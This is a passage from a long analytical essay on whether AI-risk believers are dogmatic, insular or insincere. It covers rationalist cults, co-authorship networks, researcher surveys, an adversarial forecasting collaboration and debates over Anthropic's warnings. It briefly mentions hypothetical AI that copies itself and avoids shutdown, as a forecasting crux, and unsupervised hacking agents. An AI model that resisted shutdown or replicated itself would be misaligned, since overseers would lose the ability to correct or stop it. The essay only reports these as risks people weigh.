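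Prosecutors have not charged LaSota with any of the killings, as even Ngo acknowledges in *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself*, a hostile report for a partisan outlet. She faces a federal charge of possessing guns and ammunition as a fugitive and has pleaded not guilty. Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent herself in Maryland federal prosecution*, reported in November that she would represent herself. Ngo also reports that Maryland suspended its separate firearms case against her in August.

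### Why the groups went wrong

Brennan interviewed ten people who had been associated with groups on the edges of the rationalist community, including Leverage, Black Lotus and the Zizians, and also spoke to people who remembered the community's early years. Brennan is a rationalist, and the interviewees included former partners and the father of a child's best friend. Because of these ties, they probably spoke more frankly than they would have to an outside reporter. But Brennan was writing about friends, and readers can't check what most of the anonymous interviewees said.

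One cause Brennan identifies is the sort of person who joined. Yudkowsky's Sequences seem to promise that anyone who learns to think properly can solve their own problems and help decide humanity's future, which appeals most to people with serious problems. Many members were mentally ill, out of work or barely able to pay San Francisco rents, and some were transgender people whose families had cut them off. They were easier to mistreat because they had nowhere else to go.

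But vulnerability can't be the whole explanation. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House, the first rationalist group house. He too believed that humanity's future depended on his getting out of bed and learning to program. He did, became less depressed, and now has an ordinary job and gives to charity. That belief encouraged Blume to learn a skill, but it seems to have badly harmed people who could not see anything useful to do with it.

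Brennan's second cause is the feeling that the fate of the world depends on one's own work. Few people have the skills for AI safety research or policy. Someone who thinks extinction is near and can't get such a job may attach themselves to any project that claims to help, or try desperately to repair whatever is wrong with their own mind. Dill used this kind of reasoning to persuade some people that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed, and that curing him was therefore worth almost any sacrifice of their time, money or emotional energy. The argument weighs benefits against harms in the ordinary way, but a large enough imagined benefit will outweigh any harm to the person making the sacrifice.

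Isolation made such claims harder to check. Leverage's researchers lived together, mostly dated and socialised with one another, and relied on the organisation for meals, transport and even their mail. Research teams kept secrets from each other, so the sensible teams could not see what was happening in the others. In Black Lotus, if a follower objected to something Dill had done, Dill asked several others about it and sent whichever one agreed with him to talk to the objector. Members of these groups therefore had much to lose by dissenting, and they deferred heavily to whoever seemed to understand the theory. Both are common signs of dogmatism. Taylor, who knew people in both Leverage and the Zizians, told Brennan that rationalists "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities."

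The last cause is a habit that rationalists admire and call "taking ideas seriously", which means noticing everything a convincing argument implies and acting on it. Brennan thinks this explains the Zizians' violence better than manipulation does. Some versions of decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, recommend choosing the policy you would want others to expect of you. For example, if everyone knows that a man never pays blackmailers, they have little reason to blackmail him. According to Brennan, the Zizians turned this into a rule that one should always escalate when threatened. But the rule can deter only people who know about it, and a border agent who stops a car doesn't know that the driver follows it.

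Brennan calls this explanation of the violence "unequivocal", which seems too strong. Brennan also says that the Zizians have no former members who could describe the group from inside, and that anything an outsider writes about how it worked is speculative. The defendants deny the killings or await trial, so in several cases nobody has established who acted or why. The alleged motive for Lind's murder is to stop a witness from testifying, and criminals with no interest in decision theory also kill for that reason. Brennan's best evidence is that Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. If he did kill Lind, it is hard to blame sleep deprivation or a leader's daily control, though he could have picked up a grievance from the blog as easily as a theory.

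The article's most useful finding may be that members of the groups that went wrong spent their days differently from members of healthier ones. In the groups that went wrong, people had tense conversations, sometimes ten hours long, about psychology and each other's motives. One was about whether eating the last chip signalled an intention to let one's comrades down. At Benton House, by contrast, people learned to drive and got programming jobs. Even inside Leverage, the team working on a cryptocurrency was healthier than the teams that analysed one another all day. CFAR also taught techniques for changing how people think, but it mostly tried them on outside volunteers for about an hour and dropped the ones that did not seem to help.

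These contrasts are better evidence than a list of disasters because they include groups with similar beliefs that turned out well. But they don't show whether the lack of outside work came before a group's problems or after them. Having no outside work may let a group's beliefs drift, but a group that is already falling apart may also give up its outside work and spend its time arguing.

### How many such groups should anyone expect?

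Brennan's title presupposes that there are many rationalist cults. To know whether there are more than usual, someone would have to count the cults' members, decide who belongs to the wider community, and do the same for a comparable set of people.

The proportion of rationalists who have been in harmful groups depends on how large the community is taken to be. Suppose, for illustration, that all these groups together had 150 members. That would be 15% of a community of 1,000 people who live near one another and share houses, but only 1.5% of a community of 10,000 regular participants. Several thousand people answer Alexander's surveys of his blog's readers, but reading a blog doesn't expose them to the risks of living at Leverage.

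The same uncertainty affects the killings. In a typical recent year, about six in every 100,000 people in the United States die by homicide. At that rate, a community of 10,000 people would commit about six killings in ten years, and a community of 1,000 would commit fewer than one. Courts may eventually hold Zizians responsible for four. The expected number for rationalists should be lower than these estimates, since well-educated people with good jobs commit far fewer murders than average. But the four killings all involve one small group, so statistically they are closer to one event than to four, and one event is poor evidence of a general rate.

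It is also hard to choose a group to compare rationalists with. Many groups around San Francisco with no connection to rationalism become obsessed with the inner workings of the mind, and Brennan mentions the Esalen Institute, a retreat centre on the Californian coast. Young people with insecure housing and poor mental health get into abusive households and workplaces everywhere. One of Brennan's interviewees suggested that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, just "more interestingly dysfunctional". Magazines are more likely to cover an abusive boss whose staff fought using rituals than one at a warehouse. Rationalists also publish very long accounts of their own quarrels, which makes their failures easier to find.

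Half a dozen groups still seems like a lot for a community whose active core probably numbers in the thousands, and members often gave recognisably rationalist ideas as their reasons. A fair comparison might well find that abuse is more common among rationalists than in similar communities, but until someone makes one, neither critics nor defenders can say whether the rate is unusual.

### How the community responded

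Rationalists could not expel anyone from a movement with no membership list, but their organisations could exclude people from events and programmes. Anna Salamon, one of CFAR's founders, tried to keep LaSota out of a fellowship because of her strange beliefs and behaviour at earlier events, but a committee overruled her. CFAR stopped inviting LaSota after more staff raised concerns. After the 2019 protest, and more than three years before Lind's murder, an anonymous rationalist published a warning that called the group a cult and named it the "Zizians". CFAR also barred Dill from its events in 2018 and published an account of its own mistakes in dealing with him.

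People inside the community gave some of the earliest warnings, which does not fit well with the idea that the movement protects its own members. But the community did not always act quickly. In LaSota's case, the organisation had overruled someone who saw the problem. Excluding a group can also harm its members. Leverage's researchers had to justify or apologise for their employer whenever they went to a party, so they went to fewer parties and lost touch with people who might have helped them to leave. Brennan advises staying friends with someone in a group like this and having normal conversations with them, without making them defend it.

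Yudkowsky had less to do with these groups than one might expect. Several interviewees thought the Sequences contained the raw material for a cult, but Brennan reports that Yudkowsky has kept his distance from community-building and surrounds himself with people who disagree with him. When Snyder dictated a long statement to him from jail, he refused to read it and said that people should not get an audience by committing crimes.

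### Are the stakes themselves a danger?

Critics can reply that believing everyone may soon die is itself a risk factor, however many groups have gone wrong so far and whatever the comparison rate. On this view, members see ordinary obligations as trivial compared with preventing those deaths, and a leader who claims to be essential to that work can ask for almost anything. Some of Brennan's interviewees would agree. One, who knew about the Zizians, said that such stakes give people "a story in which they matter" and in which doing strange things is justified.

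Fear of AI could help cause abusive groups even though most people who fear it lead quiet lives, just as smoking causes lung cancer even though most smokers never get it. A better objection is that the four groups fit the theory unevenly. Connection Theory was about psychology, and Black Lotus had a role-playing game and Dill. Leverage's researchers did see themselves as some of the most important people who had ever lived, but many causes besides AI can give people that idea. Taylor's account of MIRI may be stronger evidence for the critics, because she was describing the pressures of work on AI risk at one of the movement's central institutions. But it is one person's account of her own illness, and she and Alexander disagree about the cause.

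If the critics are right about the psychology, the organisations owe their staff and followers some protection, such as keeping people's work, housing and therapy separate and telling newcomers how few of them will get jobs in AI safety. The harm to members justifies this even if abuse is just as common elsewhere. But psychological harm would not make the warnings about AI false, just as nobody could have worked out how deadly COVID-19 was from the breakdowns of exhausted hospital staff.

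The groups give some reason to be careful about whose judgement to trust. Someone who lives with colleagues, depends on them for money and hears no outside criticism is a poor judge of a long abstract argument, so others should give that person's confidence less weight.

These groups also complicate the complaint that people who fear AI don't act on their beliefs. If Brennan is right, the Zizians acted on theirs all too consistently. Brennan suggests that rationalists should talk more about "ethical injunctions", or rules against doing things like murder even when there is a really good argument for doing them. Someone who follows such rules will sometimes refuse to do what their stated beliefs seem to demand, and may still be sincere about both the beliefs and the rules.

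## Is the field open to dissent and outside evidence?

A research field can also be cut off from outside criticism, though less completely than a group whose members live together. Several studies offer evidence on whether AI safety researchers hear from people outside their circle, and whether what they hear changes their minds.

### A field with its own institutions

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study threats to human survival have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

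Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows the community's forums. The student chooses a career based on what people say there, takes a job building language models, and reads safety papers on the same forums in the evenings. Funding can come from the same community. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, made large grants to the community's organisations, researchers and media projects. The fund dissolved after his exchange went bankrupt that year, but Ahmed and colleagues expect the community to remain influential because its members had already spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

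This arrangement could produce a monoculture, in which many people make the same mistake because they learned from the same sources. Suppose ten researchers each put the risk of catastrophe at 20%. Their agreement is some evidence that the figure is reasonable if they worked it out separately, but if nine of them took it from the tenth, there is only one estimate. Funders and forum readers can create a monoculture without punishing anyone, by giving their money and attention to work they already find interesting.

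Ahmed and colleagues chose to describe only one community in depth, so their study can't show that AI safety is more closed than, say, economics, where students also read the same textbooks and compete for the same few prizes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that people worried about existential risk escaped academia's problems by building their own institutions, but may have lost some of its strengths. Review by strangers is probably the most important of these strengths. A journal sends a paper to reviewers the author did not choose, who may dislike the whole approach, while comments on a forum post come mostly from people who already like the forum.

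AI safety research also extends beyond this community. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews 383 papers selected from a November 2023 search of two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data that cause a system to make errors. Many others dealt with adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input to fool the system. An engineer can work on either problem without a view on whether AI could cause human extinction. The search left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, though, so it provides little evidence of how people in the movement argue.

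### Safety and ethics researchers

Many of the movement's sharpest critics work in AI ethics, on harms such as discrimination. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard irrelevant matches. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. Only 9.5% of the papers used both safety and ethics terms.

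Roytburg and Miller then linked researchers who had written a paper together, leaving out people with a single paper, and found that 83.1% of the links joined two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. They also traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety researchers and ethics researchers. If Ann has written with Bob and Bob with Carol, the chain from Ann to Carol has two steps. They found that 58% of the chains between the two fields passed through the best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people.

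The links between the two fields are concentrated in a few dozen people mostly because of how scientists collaborate. A few prolific people with many co-authors will sit in the middle of almost any such network, and when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 1% still carried 52.9% of the chains. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random, a gap that is real but not enormous. About half of the 4,564 authors in the network had also used terms from both lists, which is hard to reconcile with two sealed communities, even if a single stray term was enough to count.

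The figures also don't show who is avoiding whom. Safety researchers did 73.5% of their collaborating with one another, and ethics researchers did 68.2% of theirs. According to Roytburg and Miller, ethics researchers see talk of extinction as a distraction from people who are suffering now, while engineers find demands for justice hard to turn into a specification. Roytburg and Miller didn't measure any other pair of neighbouring specialities, such as translation and computer vision, which might be just as far apart. A safety researcher can also learn a lot from Gebru's papers without co-writing one with her.

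### Do researchers outside the movement share the fear?

If the fear of AI came only from a closed community, most AI researchers outside it should find it baffling. AI Impacts, a small research group with close ties to the rationalist and EA movements, has surveyed such researchers four times. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, describes the latest survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

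Respondents to the survey estimated the probability that future AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median estimate was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. A year earlier, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

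The low response rate makes it hard to tell how much of the profession is worried. About 760 people put the risk at 10% or more. They are just under 4% of the people invited, so that is the worried share if everyone who didn't respond thinks the risk is negligible. If the people who didn't respond think like those who did, the share is about half. The true share is presumably between these figures, but the survey alone can't show where.

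Self-selection can make a very large difference. In the same study of a public event, people who had come to Harvard to hear about the subject answered a slightly altered version of the question, and their mean answer before the event was 50.5%. AI Impacts wrote to everyone on a list, which should produce a much less skewed sample than surveying an audience. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust its methods are, but Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* says the 2023 survey's way of asking about extinction inflates the apparent danger.

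Wording affects the answers about dates. Respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was when people could automate every occupation, they gave 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so it is hard to see why automating them all should take another 56 years, and AI Impacts has no clear explanation either. Many respondents had probably not thought much about either question before the survey. The same may well be true of extinction, so I would not treat 10% as a considered professional judgement.

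Portfolio also notes that researchers at the frontier developers are probably underrepresented in the sample, because their employers now publish less. These researchers might be more worried than others because they see the newest systems, or less worried because their jobs depend on those systems.

Even so, a fear that hundreds of ordinary AI researchers share can't be only a product of LessWrong. Some of them may have picked it up through the books and news stories that Ahmed and colleagues say the movement has influenced, and the survey can't distinguish them from researchers who reached it independently. But the answers suggest that many researchers take the danger seriously and think humanity will probably survive, which doesn't support MIRI's "upward of 90%".

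Another survey found wide concern about AI but had no question specifically about extinction. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes an MIT study of 272 experts from 37 countries, who rated 24 kinds of risk over three rounds in late 2025. They thought 18 of the 24 had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. But catastrophes included losses of more than $100 billion and severe damage to democracy or privacy, so an expert could give a high figure without expecting many deaths.

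### Eight weeks of argument

Surveys record people's views without challenging them. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tried an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The worried participants were all experts on the subject, and the organisers found them through the EA movement and the staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

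The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Participants read, made forecasts and argued online for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

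| Median answer | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

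The two groups remained far apart, and not all of the small change in their estimates came from argument. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started to take notice after the release of GPT-4.

Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result. They also did not mainly disagree about the next few years. The organisers asked participants for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical worried participant and a typical sceptic only from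 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The two groups disagreed mostly about what happens once AI is very capable and what sort of argument to trust. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the observation that a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as people did with large mammals on most continents. Worried participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps, while sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems.

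These starting points are far apart. A probability of 0.10% means odds of 1 to 999, and 25% means odds of 1 to 3. By Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, a sceptic moving from the first to the second would need evidence 333 times more likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Eight weeks of discussing arguments that most participants already partly knew was unlikely to provide that.

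The two medians moved by the same relative amount, since one fell by a fifth and the other rose by a fifth. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions can't go on disagreeing once each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows it, and so on. If the participants started from the same assumptions, somebody was being irrational, but the theorem doesn't show who. If they started from different assumptions, as they seem to have done, both groups could reasonably stay where they were. So the lack of agreement is no more evidence of dogmatism in one group than in the other.

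A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's Effective Altruism Forum summary, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, suggested that the worried side has to use longer arguments because it predicts a break with everything that has happened so far. Another commenter thought this was probably true, but that the result was still worse for the worried group, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong and theirs had failed to persuade people chosen for their forecasting record. The second commenter added that superforecasters had little to lose by moving to 2% or 3%, whereas AI safety researchers may be some of the most important people in history if they are right.

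The point about motives seems fair, and it gives worried people reason to distrust their own confidence. The forecasting record is less decisive than it looks, because superforecasters built it mostly on questions that were answered within a year or two, and nobody knows whether their skill carries over to unprecedented events decades away.

Agreement was also unlikely because the organisers chose people who ​disagreed strongly, and such people are presumably harder to persuade than someone whose estimate is 5%. Adversarial collaborations in general rarely end with one side adopting the other's view. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of scholars who had taken part in them, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated.

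Single percentages may also exaggerate the disagreement. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die that has a star on one side and may have stars on three others. Someone who counts only the known star will put the chance of rolling a star at 1/6, and someone who counts every possible star will put it at 4/6, although both know the same facts. This may explain some of the gap between 0.12% and 20%.

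The sceptics also took the risks of AI seriously. One wrote that for their side "a 1% risk is a high risk". In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and the median expert gave 62%.

### Criticism from inside

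People in AI safety often quarrel in public. When Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he attacked both it and his previous employer, OpenAI, in a thread reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). One of his posts drew 24 million views. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, describes interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research then published with twelve current and former employees of frontier developers. Irving said the companies could simply stop without waiting for one another. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her salary. By November, Alexander was arguing with Zvi and Vitalik over the same question of whether a company could stop alone.

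These people are clearly free to disagree about what to do. But Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and nearly everyone in these disputes agrees that AI could kill everyone. Disagreement about tactics doesn't show that people are free to question that shared belief. A better test is how the movement treats people who think the danger is small.

Some of the field's funders have offered money for criticism. In 2022 the Future Fund announced prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its estimates about AI, in either direction, but it collapsed before it could award them. Open Philanthropy ran a similar contest in 2023 and paid out $225,000. Its two top prizes went to an essay arguing from financial markets that investors do not expect transformative AI soon, and to one disputing MIRI's comparison of AI training with evolution. Ahmed and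 colleagues include prize competitions among the ways the community maintains itself. The prizes could do this and still be sincere, because a funder can want criticism while deciding which questions critics should answer and who judges the replies.

Prominent researchers have also announced large changes in their forecasts of when very powerful AI will arrive. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy gave a median date of about 2050. Two years later she moved it to about 2040 and explained what had changed her mind. In late 2025 Kokotajlo said that progress was somewhat slower than in *AI 2027* and that he now expected such AI around 2030. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

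Kokotajlo's change is the most telling of these, because he moved to a later, less alarming date even though the title of his own forecast contained the earlier one. But changing the date mostly shows that someone is paying attention to how fast AI is improving. A person can move the date ten years earlier, or MIRI can give up technical research for campaigning, without reconsidering whether such AI would be dangerous.

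### Checking results

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) argues that AI safety needs stricter research practices than the rest of AI research. A 99.9% success rate may be excellent by ordinary standards, but the other 0.1% could matter most if a failure would be catastrophic. The paper proposes a code of eight principles, including independent verification of results and a structured record of what remains uncertain. It also sets out levels of disclosure for findings that are dangerous or commercially secret. The code would require researchers to document their claims well enough for outsiders to check them, though it would not certify any AI as safe.

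In a pilot study, Navaie examined ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its main result. Only one met the standard for transparency, but nine gave more than a token discussion of their limitations.

The sample of ten papers is very small, and Navaie classified them alone. Navaie calculates that the true share of alignment papers with independent verification could be as high as 28%. The measure is also rather harsh, because nobody could attempt a replication until a paper was published, which is too late for the paper to cite it. The pilot has no matching sample from the rest of machine learning, so it can't show that alignment researchers check each other's work less than other researchers in machine learning do. A larger study is under way, with a second person classifying the papers.

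### Which marks of dogmatism does the evidence support?

Participants in the worried group said they would be less afraid if, by 2030, AI had not gained abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. This counts against the claim that believers protect their views from counter-evidence. It would be fairer to call them dogmatic if 2030 came, nobody had found such abilities, and they refused to lower their estimates. But these were eleven people who had volunteered to spend weeks arguing with sceptics, and they may well be more open-minded than Yudkowsky or the average person on LessWrong.

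There is some evidence of deference, though to peers more than to founders. Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the most informative cruxes for each group, including the sceptics, was whether its own peers would change their minds. They think the most likely reason is that people would take a change of mind among those they trust as a sign that something important had happened. This is a sensible way to use other people's knowledge, but it works badly if the peers are all relying on each other's judgement. None of these studies measured how much anyone defers to Yudkowsky.

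It remains unproven whether dissent harms researchers' careers. The field depends on a few funders, who could punish dissenters, but the prizes and public quarrels suggest that some kinds of dissent do no harm. Nobody seems to have compared the later grants and jobs of researchers who came to think the risk from AI was small with those of colleagues who stayed worried.

The distance between safety and ethics researchers is weak evidence for the complaint that one cause overrides all others. Safety researchers could keep their distance because they think present harms are trivial, but they could also have simply specialised, and ethics researchers keep to themselves almost as much.

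## Do the people giving the warnings believe them?

Some critics think the leaders of the frontier developers are insincere rather than dogmatic, and that they warn about extinction because it is good for business. The warnings could make the companies' products sound powerful, draw attention away from the harm AI already does, or lead to rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow.

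### What the companies could gain

The claim that the warnings are marketing rests on the idea that a dangerous product sounds like a capable one. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, the technology blogger Rod Trent (2026) calls "existential risk" Anthropic's marketing department. He says the company releases the most capable model it can, publishes a report on how dangerous capable models are, and then asks for regulation. He also finds the timing suspicious. In September 2026, Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown came within days of Coxon's resignation and an Anthropic report on the misuse of its chatbot, Claude. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

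A writer in Salon gives examples of warnings that came with a sales pitch. Anthropic's blog post announcing that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious software flaws also promoted the company's new security measures. Altman warned electricity companies about AI attacks on the grid while offering them OpenAI products that might prevent a blackout. In the Los Angeles Times' *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on* (2026), a columnist similarly accuses AI companies of selling repairs for flaws that their own models have made easy to find.

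These examples show that fear of hacking helps sell security products. But a company can't sell its customers protection against extinction, so any benefit from that warning would most likely come from investors impressed by the technology's power. The timing is also weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic filed confidentially for its listing in June and often releases new models, so almost any warning it gave in 2026 would have come close to a commercial event. The company also did not choose when Coxon resigned.

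Anthropic's listing offered a partial test of whether it believes its warnings. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the lawyers would word a risk factor as large as the end of civilisation. In the prospectus, published on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that the company also acknowledged that this concern exists within its own organisation. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the risk section at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's.

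Anthropic's prospectus was a weaker test of belief than a commentator on The State of AI, a small news site, made it sound. The commentator had argued that Anthropic could talk about extinction with little consequence until its officers and directors had to sign a statement about it. But investors can sue a company for leaving out a serious risk, so its lawyers have good reason to include anything that might matter, whatever the directors think. Jay Ritter, a finance professor quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, pointed out that companies going public commonly list a great many risks.

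The founders' letter to shareholders may be better evidence for the critics. According to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic presented the share sale as a step towards reducing the dangers of AI, which makes the danger part of the reason to invest. The offering raised a record $81 billion in November and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, though this fell to $1.3 trillion by the end of the first day's trading. Nobody knows whether the warnings attracted any investors, though they evidently did not deter them.

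### Distraction and regulation

The distraction argument is that every newspaper article about extinction takes the place of one about harms people suffer now. A Bloomberg columnist whose piece appeared in Mint thinks cybersecurity, privacy and people's control over their own lives deserve more attention than an event whose probability and path are so uncertain. The columnist repeats the computer scientist Andrew Ng's remark that such fears are like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Someone can disagree about priorities in this way without thinking the executives are pretending. The columnist, for example, thinks both ideology and money are driving Anthropic.

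Salon's writer complains more specifically that companies take the credit when a model does well on a test, but when a model hacks somebody, their executives talk as if AI were a force of nature. If a runaway cable car hit a building, the police would look for whoever released the brake. This is a fair criticism of phrases like "rogue AI", and it applies equally to executives who are sincerely afraid.

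It's less clear that the warnings reduce concern about present harms. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, suggests that Coxon's message spread partly because people were already worried about data centres and jobs. If so, the different fears reinforce one another. Anthropic's prospectus also covers phishing, malware and the concentration of wealth, which would be odd if warnings about extinction were meant to distract people from those harms.

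Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. Trent's best argument is that audits, incident reports and permission to release a model all require lawyers and government contacts, which Anthropic has and a new company lacks. Amodei proposed that AI companies in democratic countries coordinate, with government help, to limit the pace of progress. Trent calls this "a cartel with a chaplain". He also quotes David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, accusing Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

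Trent says that New York's AI safety law and similar bills apply above a threshold of about $100 million for training a model. A start-up that can't spend that much escapes the rules, which counts against his claim that the threshold would ruin a start-up. The limit on pace is the more worrying part of the plan, because it protects whichever company is already ahead.

Standing to gain from regulation doesn't show that a company's fears are insincere. The economist Bruce Yandle used the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" for alliances between people with moral and financial reasons to support the same regulation. The phrase comes from American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported because they thought drinking was wrong and bootleggers supported because they could sell more when the shops were closed. Anthropic may both believe its warnings and stand to gain from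 regulation.

### Sincere but mistaken

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, rejects the warnings for a different reason. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he accepts that the researchers believe what they say but doubts that the technology can do what they fear. He explains that an AI agent is an ordinary program that repeatedly gives a language model a goal and a description of the current situation, gets back a next step, and carries it out. He thinks the dangerous agents are those that have hacking tools and few safety checks and run unsupervised for days at a time, and that the companies could stop developing these with almost no loss of revenue.

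Newport and Trent explain the same conduct in nearly opposite ways. Trent thinks the companies talk about danger because it serves their commercial interest. Newport thinks they are acting against that interest because of an ideology, which he describes using Becker's idea of a faith in salvation by technology. He compares the companies to prophets trying to bring about a new age.

Newport may be too confident about the revenue. Customers pay for agents that can finish long tasks without help, and training an agent to persist at programming may also make it persist at hacking. He doubts that agents can become superintelligent because language models' abilities are uneven, which is a reason for caution but doesn't set a limit on future systems. Evidence that the researchers are sincere wouldn't answer him, since he already believes that they are.

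### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton, spent about three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He worked first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving. He wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". His main fear was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own, more capable successors.

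He described the two companies differently, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026). He said OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff, he said, understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. His description of OpenAI does not fit well with his claim about AI's developers in general. If he is right about OpenAI, many of its staff are not hiding a fear of extinction, because they have hardly thought about it.

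Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct. He wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the probability above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said companies keep developing it because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He added that researchers can "nudge" AI towards better behaviour but have no reliable way to align it.

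The link Marks describes between seniority and fear may suggest that people become more frightened as they learn more, but it could also reflect who joined first. People who were already worried about AI founded Anthropic, and the earliest employees are now likely to be among the most senior.

By 10 September Coxon's announcement had more than 150 million views, and the singer Sheryl Crow had urged her followers to take him seriously. According to Forlini, the journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" without showing any specific negligence that someone could correct. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that Coxon was not a whistleblower, because he had revealed no secret information about either company. Forlini agreed that he should have been more specific but thought he had made it easier for other researchers to speak.

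Lorenz and Krietzberg have a point that Coxon gave the public little new evidence about whether AI is dangerous. But he also made a claim about what AI researchers believe, and he had first-hand knowledge of that. Two senior colleagues who still worked at Anthropic confirmed the claim under their own names. Hubinger's admission that the company has no plan is especially hard to explain as marketing, because it is much less flattering than saying the company's product might be powerful enough to kill everyone.

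### Shares and costly signals

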